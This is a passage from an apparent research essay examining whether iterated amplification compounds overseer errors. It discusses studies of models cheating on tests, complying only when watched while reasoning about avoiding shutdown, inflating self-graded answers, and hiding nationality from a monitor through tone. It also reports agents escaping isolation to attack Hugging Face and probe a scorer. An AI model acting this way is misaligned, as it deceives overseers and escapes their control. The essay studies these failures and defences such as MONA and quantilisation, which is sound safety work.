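The effect fits Turner's point that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to the output. If the instructions allow cheating, a model can cheat out of obedience, and training strengthens that obedience. If the instructions don't mention cheating but the model knows its developers wouldn't want it, cheating requires some willingness to act against them. Training strengthens that willingness, which can affect the model's behavior in many situations besides coding tests.

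The same applies to the transit budget. Suppose H tells the model to leave out pipes and cables because another office will price them. The model writes a budget without them, H's team approves it, and the model learns to follow instructions. Now suppose H doesn't mention them, and the model leaves them out because it knows H would reject the full cost. H's team may approve the same budget and give it the same score, but the reward strengthens concealment. If the model left them out because it never thought of them, the reward strengthens neither instruction-following nor concealment.

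Premise 3 therefore can't rest on the reward alone. What a model learns from an overseer's mistake also depends on how the model understands its own behavior when it benefits from the mistake, and developers have some control over that understanding. H can use this control without knowing about the pipes, because a general permission to exploit flaws covers flaws that nobody has noticed. However, the permission doesn't make the budgets more accurate, and the model in the coding experiment still cheated almost every time.

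The dependence on framing also limits how far the original coding result applies to honest mistakes. The exploits were blatant, and the model had been trained on text that described them as cheating. The model may not associate a wrong sum at the end of a sound solution with cheating. Rewarding such errors could then make them more common without making the model more willing to deceive. The study also used flawed automatic tests, so it doesn't show whether subtler misjudgments by a person, working alone or with AI assistants, would have the same effect.

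### Complying only when watched

*Training Natural Schemers*, published in October 2026, removes the grading error to test whether a model would learn to behave differently when unwatched if the reward never favoured doing so. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues first used synthetic documents and example tasks to train Kimi K2.6, a large model whose weights are public, to value the total help it gives to all users over time, treat rules as means to an end, and understand signs that someone is monitoring it. None of this material showed a model acting differently under observation.

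The researchers then trained the model with RL in three settings. In each, they rewarded it for following a company rule that made it less helpful. In the sales setting, the rule was to push customers towards an expensive plan even though the free one suited them. A file recorded whether a reviewer was watching, and the rules included a warning that the company might take the model out of service if a review found a violation.

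A reviewer was watching in every training episode, so a model that always followed the rule would have earned the same reward as one that followed it only when watched. To tell them apart, the researchers measured how often the model complied when watched and subtracted how often it complied when unwatched, a difference they call the oversight flip. As a control, they ran the same RL on the original model after teaching it only how to use the tools and read the monitoring file.

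| Setting | Before RL | After RL | Control after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push customers to the expensive plan | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.06 to 0.39 |
| Skip code checks for users who don't pay | 0.01 | 0.61 | No flip |
| Send sensitive questions to a weaker model | 0.18 | 0.43 | No flip |

The figures after RL are averages over four runs, except for the control's range in the sales setting, which covers four separate runs. In its written reasoning, the model often weighed the harm of overcharging one customer against all the future customers it couldn't help if a reviewer had it shut down. This kind of reasoning appeared in 92–100% of the cases where the model complied under observation after RL, compared with 2–26% before. A policy trained in one setting also complied selectively in the other two.

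This is the clearest case so far of a model whose behaviour tracks what its overseer can see. In this respect it resembles the training game. But as Mitrani Hadida and colleagues stress, the reward contained no mistakes, so the experiment can't show that an overseer's misjudgments cause such tracking. The gap in oversight was that the overseer didn't see everything the model did. Similarly, H's team might correctly score every budget it sees and still miss others that the model writes.

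Selective compliance also earned no more reward than constant compliance. The model's earlier traits seem to have determined which one it learned, since the control mostly didn't learn to comply selectively. As with inoculation prompting, models that understood their situation differently learned different behaviors from the same reward. The comparison is imperfect because the control had far less fine-tuning of any kind, and the researchers worded the requests in each setting to elicit as much of the relevant reasoning as possible.

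Several of the study's results count against this conclusion. The researchers stopped each run once compliance under observation levelled off. When they continued the runs on sensitive questions, the average flip fell from about 0.42 to 0.10 in the smaller checks made during training, because the model also began to comply when unobserved. In the sales setting, the flip hardly fell. The effect appeared fully in one other model and partly in another, but not in the Nemotron models.

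It also did not spread to a different kind of conflict. In an independent test, the model had to summarise a spreadsheet that recommended replacing the model. It misrepresented the recommendation in 13% of cases before RL, and in 4.5% to 11% afterwards. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues also cite Hopman and colleagues, who found earlier in 2026 that ordinary models working as agents rarely schemed unless someone prompted them to, and that small changes to the set-up could make the scheming disappear.

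The experiments support a weaker claim than premise 3. Flawed rewards can make models more misleading, and rewarded cheating can spread to serious misconduct. Both effects vary a great deal with the model's starting traits, how the task is framed and whether honest work is a realistic alternative. No experiment here started with an amplified overseer's honest mistakes and produced a model that predicts what the overseer will believe.

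### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gave an example of AI agents' interest in a grader outside a controlled experiment. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

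METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than looking for the answers to the test. This knowledge would be useful to a policy that models its overseer, because the policy could use what the scorer checks to work out what it misses.

The incident can't establish that mistakes in earlier grading taught the agents to care about scorers, because no comparison group had the same training without the grading errors. Accurate grading could have produced the same interest, since a model that knows the criteria will score better under almost any grader. The agents were also taking a test of hacking, which may have made breaking into a system seem like a natural way to find something out.

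The number of agents adds less evidence than it seems to, because they were sharing messages and a few could have started the idea, with hundreds of others following. METR also had to infer the agents' motives from what they wrote and did, which can show that they wanted to understand the scorer but not which part of their training made them want to.

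## When the trained model becomes part of the next overseer

A model that learns to mislead its overseer does limited harm if the next overseer notices the habit and trains it away. According to Premise 4, amplification will often fail to correct the habit because the team that should notice it now includes the model that learned it. None of the experiments described so far made a trained model part of the next overseer.

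### Two rounds of transit budgets

In round one, H and copies of the starting model, $M_0$, score the budgets that $M_1$ writes during training. As before, the team overlooks the pipes and cables, and $M_1$ ends up omitting them almost every time.

In round two, $M_1$ replaces $M_0$ on the team, and the team scores budgets written by $M_2$. To check whether $M_2$'s budget for a line to the harbour is complete, H asks one copy of $M_1$ what such a budget should cover, another what similar lines have cost, and a third whether this budget leaves anything out.

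The copies may fail to mention the pipes. $M_0$ failed to mention them too, and nothing in round one taught $M_1$ about them, so the new team has the same blind spot as the old one. It could even do slightly worse. If $M_0$ mentioned the pipes in one of every twenty answers, and those complete budgets lost to incomplete ones, $M_1$ will mention them less often.

More outputs can also fall inside the blind spot. $M_2$ probably starts from $M_1$'s parameters, so most of its first budgets already omit the pipes, compared with perhaps 3% of $M_1$'s. The team then makes more mistakes, although it is no worse at judging any given budget.

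Or $M_1$'s answers may keep H from finding the error. Suppose H has a vague doubt about the harbour budget and asks whether anything is missing. $M_1$ replies that the budget follows the standard headings, because H approved of this kind of reassurance in round one, and H drops the matter. A habit of giving answers that H accepts is enough to cause this, even if $M_1$ doesn't aim to affect $M_2$'s score. However, a policy that predicts what H will believe could also hide errors that never came up in its own training.

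Developers could tell these cases apart by asking the round-one team to rescore $M_2$'s budgets. If the old team accepts them as readily as the new one, $M_1$'s answers have not made the overseer worse, and any rise in mistakes comes from what $M_2$ writes. If the old team makes fewer mistakes, the new assistants are causing the extra ones.

A single misleading answer might be enough to make H's verdict wrong. Researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety non-profit, note that a bad answer anywhere in a tree of questions can spread to the rest of the tree. If H asks ten questions and each copy asks ten more, H's verdict depends on 110 answers. If each has a 1% chance of being misleading, there is a 67% chance that at least one is. Most misleading answers would do little damage if H compares answers with each other, but a wrong answer to "is anything missing?" leaves H with nothing to compare.

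### What voting can remove

The obvious defence is to ask several copies the same question and combine their answers. Christiano calls this reliability amplification. If each of three checks is wrong with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

Voting reduces an error rate of 10% to 2.8%. If distillation preserves the improvement and the next round uses voting again, the rate falls to 0.23%. Voting doesn't correct errors caused by a blind spot that all the voters share, and the last row of this table assumes that each round of training also makes outputs in that blind spot five times as common.

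| Source of error | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes, majority of three | 10% | 2.8% | 0.23% |
| Shared blind spot, outputs unchanged | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Shared blind spot, outputs move into it | 1% | 5% | 25% |

The factor of five is invented, and it can't hold for a third round, because 125% of outputs would then be in the blind spot. Any smaller factor above one would produce the same result, but later.

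A developer could easily miss this by testing each overseer on a fixed set of outputs collected before training. The overseer ends up wrong on about a quarter of the outputs it is actually scoring, but its total error on the fixed set falls from about 11% to about 1.2%, which makes amplification look very successful.

H could require unanimous approval instead of a majority, so that a single copy that remembers the pipes can block the budget. This would reject more good budgets, and it would still let the bad one through if no copy remembers the pipes.

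A better reason to doubt premise 4 is that training may have left the model's knowledge intact, even though it changed how the model writes budgets. A model that omits the pipes when it writes a budget may still list them when H asks, in a separate question, what a new line costs. In that case, the next overseer has everything it needs to detect the omissions.

### A model trained on its own approval

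The experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Zhou trained Qwen models on school mathematics problems, using the models' own verdicts as the reward. For each training question, the model wrote four answers and judged each one without seeing the correct answer. Training made the answers it accepted more likely and the ones it rejected less likely. Zhou used a separate answer key, kept out of training, to measure how many answers were correct.

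In the main runs, a 4-billion-parameter model went from accepting 72% of its own answers to accepting 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's acceptance hardly moved relative to accuracy. So the judge's reward caused the inflation, rather than the training method alone.

Zhou also gave a frozen copy of the original judge wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the acceptance rate rose from 44% to 93%. The number of wrong answers barely changed, and the later ones that fooled the judge were shorter on average, so padding doesn't explain the increase. This is a clear case of a blind spot widening, since the judge stayed the same and only the outputs changed.

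The new errors also fooled judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen 4 billion, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run where the panel held up best. Over three runs, it accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training. Zhou describes this as a blind spot that the model families share. The judges' correlated mistakes explain part of the panel's failure, but it failed mainly because each judge had become so easy to fool. Three independent judges with the same individual error rates would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers in the best run.

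Rewarding the model for satisfying the whole panel raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which took no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy didn't change. For H's team, this suggests that adding more copies to vote on the finished budget may teach the next model to write budgets that convince a wider range of readers.

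The damage was limited by how often the model was wrong to begin with. If FPR is again the false-positive rate and FNR is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, then

$$\text{acceptance} - \text{accuracy} = (1-\text{accuracy})\,\mathrm{FPR} - \text{accuracy}\,\mathrm{FNR} \;\le\; 1-\text{accuracy}.$$

In the main runs, this limited the gap to 79 percentage points, and the gap reached 74. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a short fixed format without reasoning first. When the model could reason before answering, it was right on 76% to 88% of questions and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. Over five rounds of training, acceptance levelled off near 90%. Errors that accumulate over rounds in this way soon reach a ceiling, but it is high on tasks that the model mostly fails.

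Even then, inflation didn't always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs but didn't rise in the other two.

### Answering before judging

Zhou tried to fix the judge by telling it to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer if it was unsure, but it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept only a match. The same model then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could still see the answer it was judging.

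The model could already solve 93% of these problems. Seeing someone else's answer had apparently drawn it towards agreement, even under instructions to check. A judge that reaches its own answer independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so

$$\mathrm{FPR} \le 1 - \text{the judge's own accuracy}.$$

A rate of 72% is far above the limit of 7% here, so the judge can't have been working independently. Hiding the answer until the judge had finished gave almost the same result as committing first.

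A judge that commits to its own answer first also works as a training reward. Zhou repeated the training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed flat, so the new reward prevented the damage but did not make the model better at mathematics.

This result counts against premise 4, because asking a copy to solve the problem without showing it the proposed answer is a small amount of amplification. H could likewise have a copy of $M_1$ list the costs of a harbour line before showing it the budget. If $M_1$ still has the information about the pipes, H can use the list to spot their omission from $M_2$'s budget, even though $M_1$ tends to omit them from budgets too.

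The defence fails if the copies can't answer the question. On programming problems, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs and compared how often they accepted their choice with how often it worked. When an 8-billion-parameter judge committed to its own solution first, the gap fell from 38 to 23 percentage points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. Similarly, if $M_1$ omits the pipes nine times in ten when it lists costs, the limit on false positives is 90%.

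The method also needs a final answer that the judge can match exactly. Two honest budgets for the same line will never agree to the dollar, so H would have to decide how large a difference is suspicious, and a dishonest budget could stay just within that limit. Some of the improvement in the Gemma runs may also come from longer reasoning, since the judge that solved problems first could use up to 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge only 256.

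Unlike in iterated amplification, a single model judged itself in Zhou's set-up, with no human, no assistants and no splitting of questions into parts. The judge therefore had no advantage over the model in training, whereas H's team should have one. No trained model answered sub-questions for the judge of its successor, so the experiment can't show whether $M_1$ would keep that judge from noticing $M_2$'s errors. It gives strong evidence both that a blind spot can widen and spread to other judges and that one well-chosen sub-question can close it when the copies know the answer.

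### Mistakes that models have in common

Committing first protects the overseer only as far as the judge and the model in training make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so they subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

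$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance, and higher values mean their mistakes are more similar.

They compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Each comparison was between models from different developers, so the result doesn't just reflect one company's models resembling each other. $M_1$ and $M_2$ would presumably be much more alike than those pairs, since they share the same ancestry and much of the same training.

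Judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. In one case, a large Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model correct 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The pattern held for all nine judges, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, but it was weaker for more capable judges.

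Another experiment trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones. The stronger models improved most on tasks where the two made different mistakes. Iterated amplification instead supervises each model with copies of its immediate predecessor, which is likely to make similar mistakes. Christiano favors this arrangement because the predecessor should understand what the new model is doing. It may well understand, but it is also the assistant least likely to notice an omission that both models tend to make.

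These results are correlations on multiple-choice questions. A causal test would require making a model less similar without also making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that. The results also don't measure whether similarity grows from one generation of a single model to the next.

### A chain of overseers

The risk across many rounds depends on how reliably each overseer controls its successor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on this for nested oversight, where a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. All $n$ steps have to succeed, so they multiplied the probabilities:

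$$P_{\mathrm{success}} = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p_j.$$

If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 60% of the time. Using fewer steps removes some chances to fail but makes each overseer face a much stronger model, so an intermediate number of steps works best.

To estimate the probabilities, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about 91% of the time. They then calculated how well the best chain would do if the final model's general capability were 400 points above the first overseer's.

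| Game | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate: a judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia: a group tries to identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code: a model checks a program for hidden flaws | 10.0% |
| Wargames: a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than it is, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. But the stronger players worked against their overseers because they were instructed to, while H's team starts with a harmless model, so the low numbers aren't a forecast for iterated amplification. In the programming game, stronger models won more often mainly because they produced working backdoors more often. Once a backdoor worked, the stronger models were no better than weaker ones at getting it past the checker.

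The multiplication also assumes something close to premise 4. It treats one lost game as the failure of the whole chain, which no later overseer can repair. It also treats the steps as independent, though Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other in ways that make errors compound or fade. If $M_1$ comes out of round one with a habit of reassuring H, round two is less likely to succeed than the formula assumes, but if a later team catches the habit, the formula is too pessimistic.

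### Whether corrigibility survives

Christiano expects defects to fade. He argues that a system becomes misaligned only if something optimises for the wrong thing, not just because it combines many parts. So he wants to begin with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. Each team of agents then only has to handle a model slightly more capable than the last.

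Buck Shlegeris, one of his co-authors on the 2018 paper, guessed that Yudkowsky would say a trusted system nearly as intelligent as the next one would be extremely useful. But Yudkowsky would add, Shlegeris thought, that developers are unlikely to have one, because even the first step requires a learner that may already be dangerous.

Yudkowsky's own objection uses the example of a large group of decent people who run a computer program by hand. Each person follows a few rules and none of them can see what the program is for, so their decency has no effect on what it does. Likewise, if H's copies each see one small piece of a transit plan, their good intentions may have no effect on the plan as a whole. Christiano agrees that well-meaning agents can together carry out harmful optimisation. He thinks the dispute is about whether people can divide up difficult thinking in a way that avoids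 this, and he wants experiments to settle it.

Another of Yudkowsky's objections bears more directly on inherited blind spots. AlphaGo, the Go program that Christiano uses as a model for amplification, improved by searching for good moves and then learning to find them faster. But every game ended in a win or a loss, and those results kept correcting it. Yudkowsky imagines a Go network that learns only to reach faster the opinion it would have reached by thinking longer, with no outside check on whether that opinion is any good. Christiano accepts that amplification can't beat letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expects that people given that time would eventually reach good enough answers. That may be true of H in the long run, but over a few rounds, a team that has never heard of the pipes could just become faster and more confident at pricing lines without them.

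They also disagree less about RL than it might seem. Yudkowsky was most interested in the possibility of imitating people exactly, since this would avoid rewarding a model for winning their approval. Christiano doesn't think exact imitation is feasible. He relies on the overseer being smarter than the model and able to see into its reasoning. He said he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if this turned out to be impossible.

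In *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018), he offered $10,000 for the best evidence against his approach. Other obstacles he thought might "totally kill" it included errors that amplification makes larger and that developers can't easily control, and the possibility that amplification doesn't preserve corrigibility. Half the money went to Wei Dai, for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility from small pieces of a task. Eric Langlois, who won $3,000 for an argument about security amplification, also warned that H's team will be tempted to search through possible actions for the one with the best outcome, which fails if H misjudges some of the outcomes.

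One commenter asked why even the first round should preserve alignment in extreme situations, which training can't easily test. Christiano replied that he mainly needed the model to stay corrigible in those situations. He thought corrigibility was probably easy enough to learn, though he was far from certain. He was less confident that developers could prevent catastrophic failures in unfamiliar situations.

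Part of the disagreement is about whether anything pulls a slightly defective model back toward corrigibility. Christiano expects that something does. Another critic argues that a model learns only to behave like a corrigible agent, without learning the underlying concept, and that each round checks the new model against the previous one rather than against the original idea. Small hidden errors would then drift in a random direction over many rounds, with nothing to correct them.

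A simple formula shows how much depends on this. Let $x_n$ be the share of answers in which the model misleads H after round $n$. Suppose that each round keeps a fraction $a$ of the old problem and adds a little more, $\varepsilon$:

$$x_{n+1} = a\,x_n + \varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and the first model is honest, the problem levels off at 5% when each overseer removes a fifth of it ($a = 0.8$). If $a = 1$, it reaches 20% after twenty rounds. If $a = 1.2$, it is past 25% after ten rounds and still accelerating.

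Nobody has measured $a$ for iterated amplification, and it probably varies with the kind of mistake. For mistakes that H's team can see, it should be well below 1, as Christiano expects. For a blind spot that the copies share and that training rewards, it could be above 1 until most outputs fall within it. Zhou's judges provide an example of each kind, since the same model missed most of the errors when it judged answers on sight and caught nearly all of them when it had to answer first. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for things that no copy would mention even if H asked directly, and weak for things the copies know but have learned to leave out.

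### An unfinished experiment

*Announcing the Farlamp project* describes Richard Möhn's plan to measure much the same thing. He would take the code from the 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, adapt it from imitation to RL, make the overseer fail some of the time, and record how this affected the failure rate of the whole system. He wanted to know when amplification and distillation make failures more or less common. Christiano funded the work.

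By the time Möhn left alignment research in 2020, he had analysed how overseer failures might affect both versions and reported first experiments with a very small imitation-trained model on easy tasks. He had not yet made the comparison with RL, and nobody seems to have completed it since.

The 2018 toy problems would still suit such a test. Their right answers are known, so researchers could build one systematic error into the overseer and count how many outputs exploit it in each round. Running the same rounds with imitation and with RL would show how much of the growth in exploitation comes from the reward. Researchers could also swap the trained assistants for clean copies partway through. If the overseer then caught errors it had been missing, the trained assistants' answers must have been keeping it from catching them.

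## Limiting optimisation against the overseer

Premise 2 depends on a search that finds outputs the overseer overrates. If developers could weaken that search, then even if H's team kept forgetting the pipes and cables, the model would forget them only about as often as the team does. Several remedies are meant to weaken the search by changing how the policy learns from the overseer, while leaving the overseer as it is. (Inoculation prompting also changes training, but the model goes on exploiting the flaw.) These remedies tend to reduce performance, because the same search also finds good plans that nobody on the team would have thought of.

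### Copying the overseer's answers

The simplest remedy is imitation, which trains the model to make the team's own budgets more likely:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \mathrm{Amplify}^H(M)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

This formula uses budgets that come from the team and does not include the team's opinion of the model's own budgets. A model that finds a budget that would fool H therefore gains nothing from it.

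The team's own errors remain, and choosing demonstrations can reintroduce the search for outputs that H rates highly. If H collects 1,000 draft budgets and keeps the one that looks best, H may well be overrating that budget, and a model that imitates H's choices will learn to produce such budgets directly.

Researchers at FAR AI rated several training methods by how able a model would be to exploit the models that supervise it, and how much incentive it would have to do so:

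| Method | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Plain imitation of people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification | High | Low | Medium |

The researchers say their ratings are subjective, and the ratings are not based on measurements. Imitative amplification gets the highest rating for the model's ability to exploit the overseer because the overseer contains copies of the model, which may be able to identify its own weaknesses. Its advantage over RL comes entirely from the model's low incentive to exploit the overseer.

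### Why anyone would give up imitation

Ought, a non-profit that studied how people can divide up hard questions, began with factored cognition, in which a team splits a question and assembles an answer from the parts. It later switched to factored evaluation, in which the team divides the work of judging an answer that someone else has proposed. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained that in iterated amplification, developers would distil factored cognition by imitating the team's answers, but factored evaluation by using RL to optimise for the scores the team gives.

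Wei Dai asked why anyone would want the RL version. People normally choose RL because nobody can demonstrate the task, because scores are easier to get than demonstrations, or because they want the model to outperform its demonstrator. To him, none of these reasons seemed to apply. An amplified overseer can demonstrate the task at the level the new model is meant to reach, and later rounds can raise that level.

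Christiano replied that the method has to compete with whatever other developers are using. He couldn't see how imitation would keep up unless RL added nothing, in which case nobody would need to worry about RL. He also agreed with another participant that it may be much easier for a model with limited computing power to find an answer the overseer approves of than to reproduce the overseer's own answer.

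Some good actions also work for reasons that are very hard to discover. A model trained on a lot of data might recognise a good transit route without anyone being able to explain why it is good. A team that accepts only what it understands would reject the route. Amplification might eventually supply the explanation, but Christiano expected that by then more capable models would be finding routes even harder to explain.

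Dai wasn't sure that RL would deliver this advantage. An overseer that takes ten times as much compute to run as the policy can't score every attempt, so he suspected that the policy would have to build its own rough model of the overseer and search for answers that this model predicts the overseer would approve. His concern was performance, since such a policy could test fewer candidates, but his account also describes the overseer-modelling policy in premise 3.

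Hubinger preferred his own version, which used imitation to train the answers and a separate signal to train transparency. Dai was much more optimistic about this version because a model could game only the transparency score. Hubinger had also mentioned that developers could make transparency a requirement to meet instead of a score to maximise, and Dai took up the idea. Hubinger didn't favour it because he wanted training to push hard towards transparency. He also doubted that a requirement would prevent much gaming, since a model might develop aims of its own that gaming would help it achieve.

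The disagreement depends largely on how much RL adds to imitation of a good amplified overseer, and neither side had a measurement. The 2018 toy experiments can't provide one because they used only imitation.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers can also use RL but limit how much it optimises the policy. Christiano suggested first training a model to imitate the overseer and then keeping the RL policy close to that model, for instance with the KL penalty described earlier.

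The penalty depends on the policy's overall distance from the starting policy and puts no fixed limit on any one output. Suppose that 3% of the imitator's budgets omit the pipes. A policy that writes only those budgets, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.03) \approx 3.5$. With $\beta = 0.1$, its penalty is 0.35 points. If omitting the pipes raises the average score by more than that, the policy scores higher than the imitator even after the penalty. For an exploit that the imitator produces once in 100 million outputs, the penalty would be 1.84 points, which is more than the exploit could gain on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 0.02$, that penalty falls to 0.37 points.

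A change to equally rare honest budgets would incur exactly the same penalty. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, that the distance has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. Developers also can't easily choose the right $\beta$ if the overseer doesn't notice the exploits.

Quantilisation, a proposal by Jessica Taylor, sets a firm limit. It takes a trusted distribution $P$ of outputs, ranks the outputs by the overseer's score, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. In the version that *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines, each output above the cut-off has probability $P(y)/q$, each output below it has probability zero, and any that tie at the cut-off share what is left. No output can therefore become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so for any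 set $B$ of bad outputs,

$$Q(B) \le \frac{P(B)}{q}.$$

Sampling from the 1% of outputs that the overseer rates highest makes a rare bad output at most 100 times more likely, however badly the overseer misjudges it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody can be sure that any particular apple is good.

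The limit is much more useful for some failures than for others:

| Bad output | Share in the trusted distribution | Highest possible share, top 10% | Highest possible share, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborate false budget | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Unusual omission | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Forgotten pipes | 3% | 30% | 100% |

Elaborate deceit stays rare because an honest team would almost never produce it by accident. But every budget in the top 1% could be one where the team forgot the pipes, since those budgets fit the $2 billion limit most easily. Quantilisation is weakest against blind spots that already affect much of the team's own work.

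The limit also weakens over iterated amplification if each round's model supplies the trusted distribution for the next. Two rounds at 1% can make an output up to 10,000 times as likely as it was under the first distribution, and four rounds up to 100 million times, enough in principle to make the elaborate false budget the normal output. Developers could instead measure every round against the first distribution, but then later models couldn't move far beyond what the first team might have written.

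Nobody has a good rule for choosing $q$. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how an agent could set its own threshold, and Dai asked how much performance developers would have to give up to be safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doesn't expect weaker optimisation to be worthwhile, because it limits good planning along with bad. Limiting optimisation also relies on the assumption that exploits take more optimisation to find than good behaviour does. This is often false on hard tasks, for example when a model happens to find an exploit ten times as often as a correct answer.

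### Search at run time

Christiano thought that such limits were tricky but might help. His larger objection was that developers would still need to fix the overseer's weaknesses. Searching through many possible actions for the one with the highest evaluation is a powerful general method, and he thought developers would have to let an AI use it at run time to stay competitive. The evaluation must then withstand that search, even if training involved no such search. Amplification is also a kind of search. If H asks ten copies for their best plan, and each copy compares ten plans of its own, the team has compared 100 plans using judgments that share the same blind spots.

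Dai replied that the overseer's own search is likely to be safer than the search in RL. The overseer knows the situation, so it can decide how many candidates to consider and avoid ways of generating them that might trigger a flaw in its judgment. In RL, the designers must set safeguards for every situation in advance.

A simple calculation supports Dai when the search is small. If H draws $n$ plans from a trusted model and picks its favourite, a bad plan can be picked only if it is among the $n$. The chance of that is at most $n$ times the bad plan's usual frequency, so picking the best of 100 plans has the same limit as quantilising at 1%. RL without a penalty has no such limit and can turn a one-in-10,000 exploit into the model's standard answer. But the limit on H's choice loosens as H samples more plans, and Christiano's argument is strongest for difficult tasks that require a wide search.

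### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, limits which consequences of an action can affect its reward. Suppose a policy writes a checklist of costs, which H's team then uses to score the policy's budget. In ordinary RL, a good score for the budget also reinforces the earlier checklist. The budget passes more easily if the checklist omits the pipes, so training favours leaving them out.

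Ordinary RL chooses the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises the current reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA instead maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the step led to. H's team would score the checklist on whether it looks useful, and the budget's later score would have no effect on it. The policy can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

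Farquhar and colleagues call an exploit multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. They tested MONA on three tasks that allow such exploits, giving it the same rewards for each step as ordinary RL.

In the first task, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model graded whether the tests were correct but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The policy trained with ordinary RL learned to write trivial tests and programs that did little more than pass them. The MONA policy earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

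In the second, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The policy trained with ordinary RL learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, and then rejected the English applicant. The MONA policy didn't learn this code, and it reached about the best score possible without using nationality.

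The third was a grid game in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original project's released data, that an agent trained with ordinary RL exploited the camera in 91.5% of games. The MONA agent never did, and it behaved as intended in 99.9% of games.

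### When the overseer's forecast lets the exploit back in

The programming result depends partly on the grader. The podcast host Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the MONA policy didn't write trivial tests, which were correct and easy to write. Lindner said the grader probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thinks this is realistic because the first step of an exploit usually looks odd to people and scores a little worse than a sensible step.

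A person would find it odd for an agent to push a box in front of a camera, but a team that has never heard of the pipes wouldn't notice that they were missing from a checklist. The team might give the checklist the same score with or without the pipes, and then even a small preference for short checklists would remove them. MONA would have stopped the later budget from rewarding the omission, but the team still wouldn't know to penalise it.

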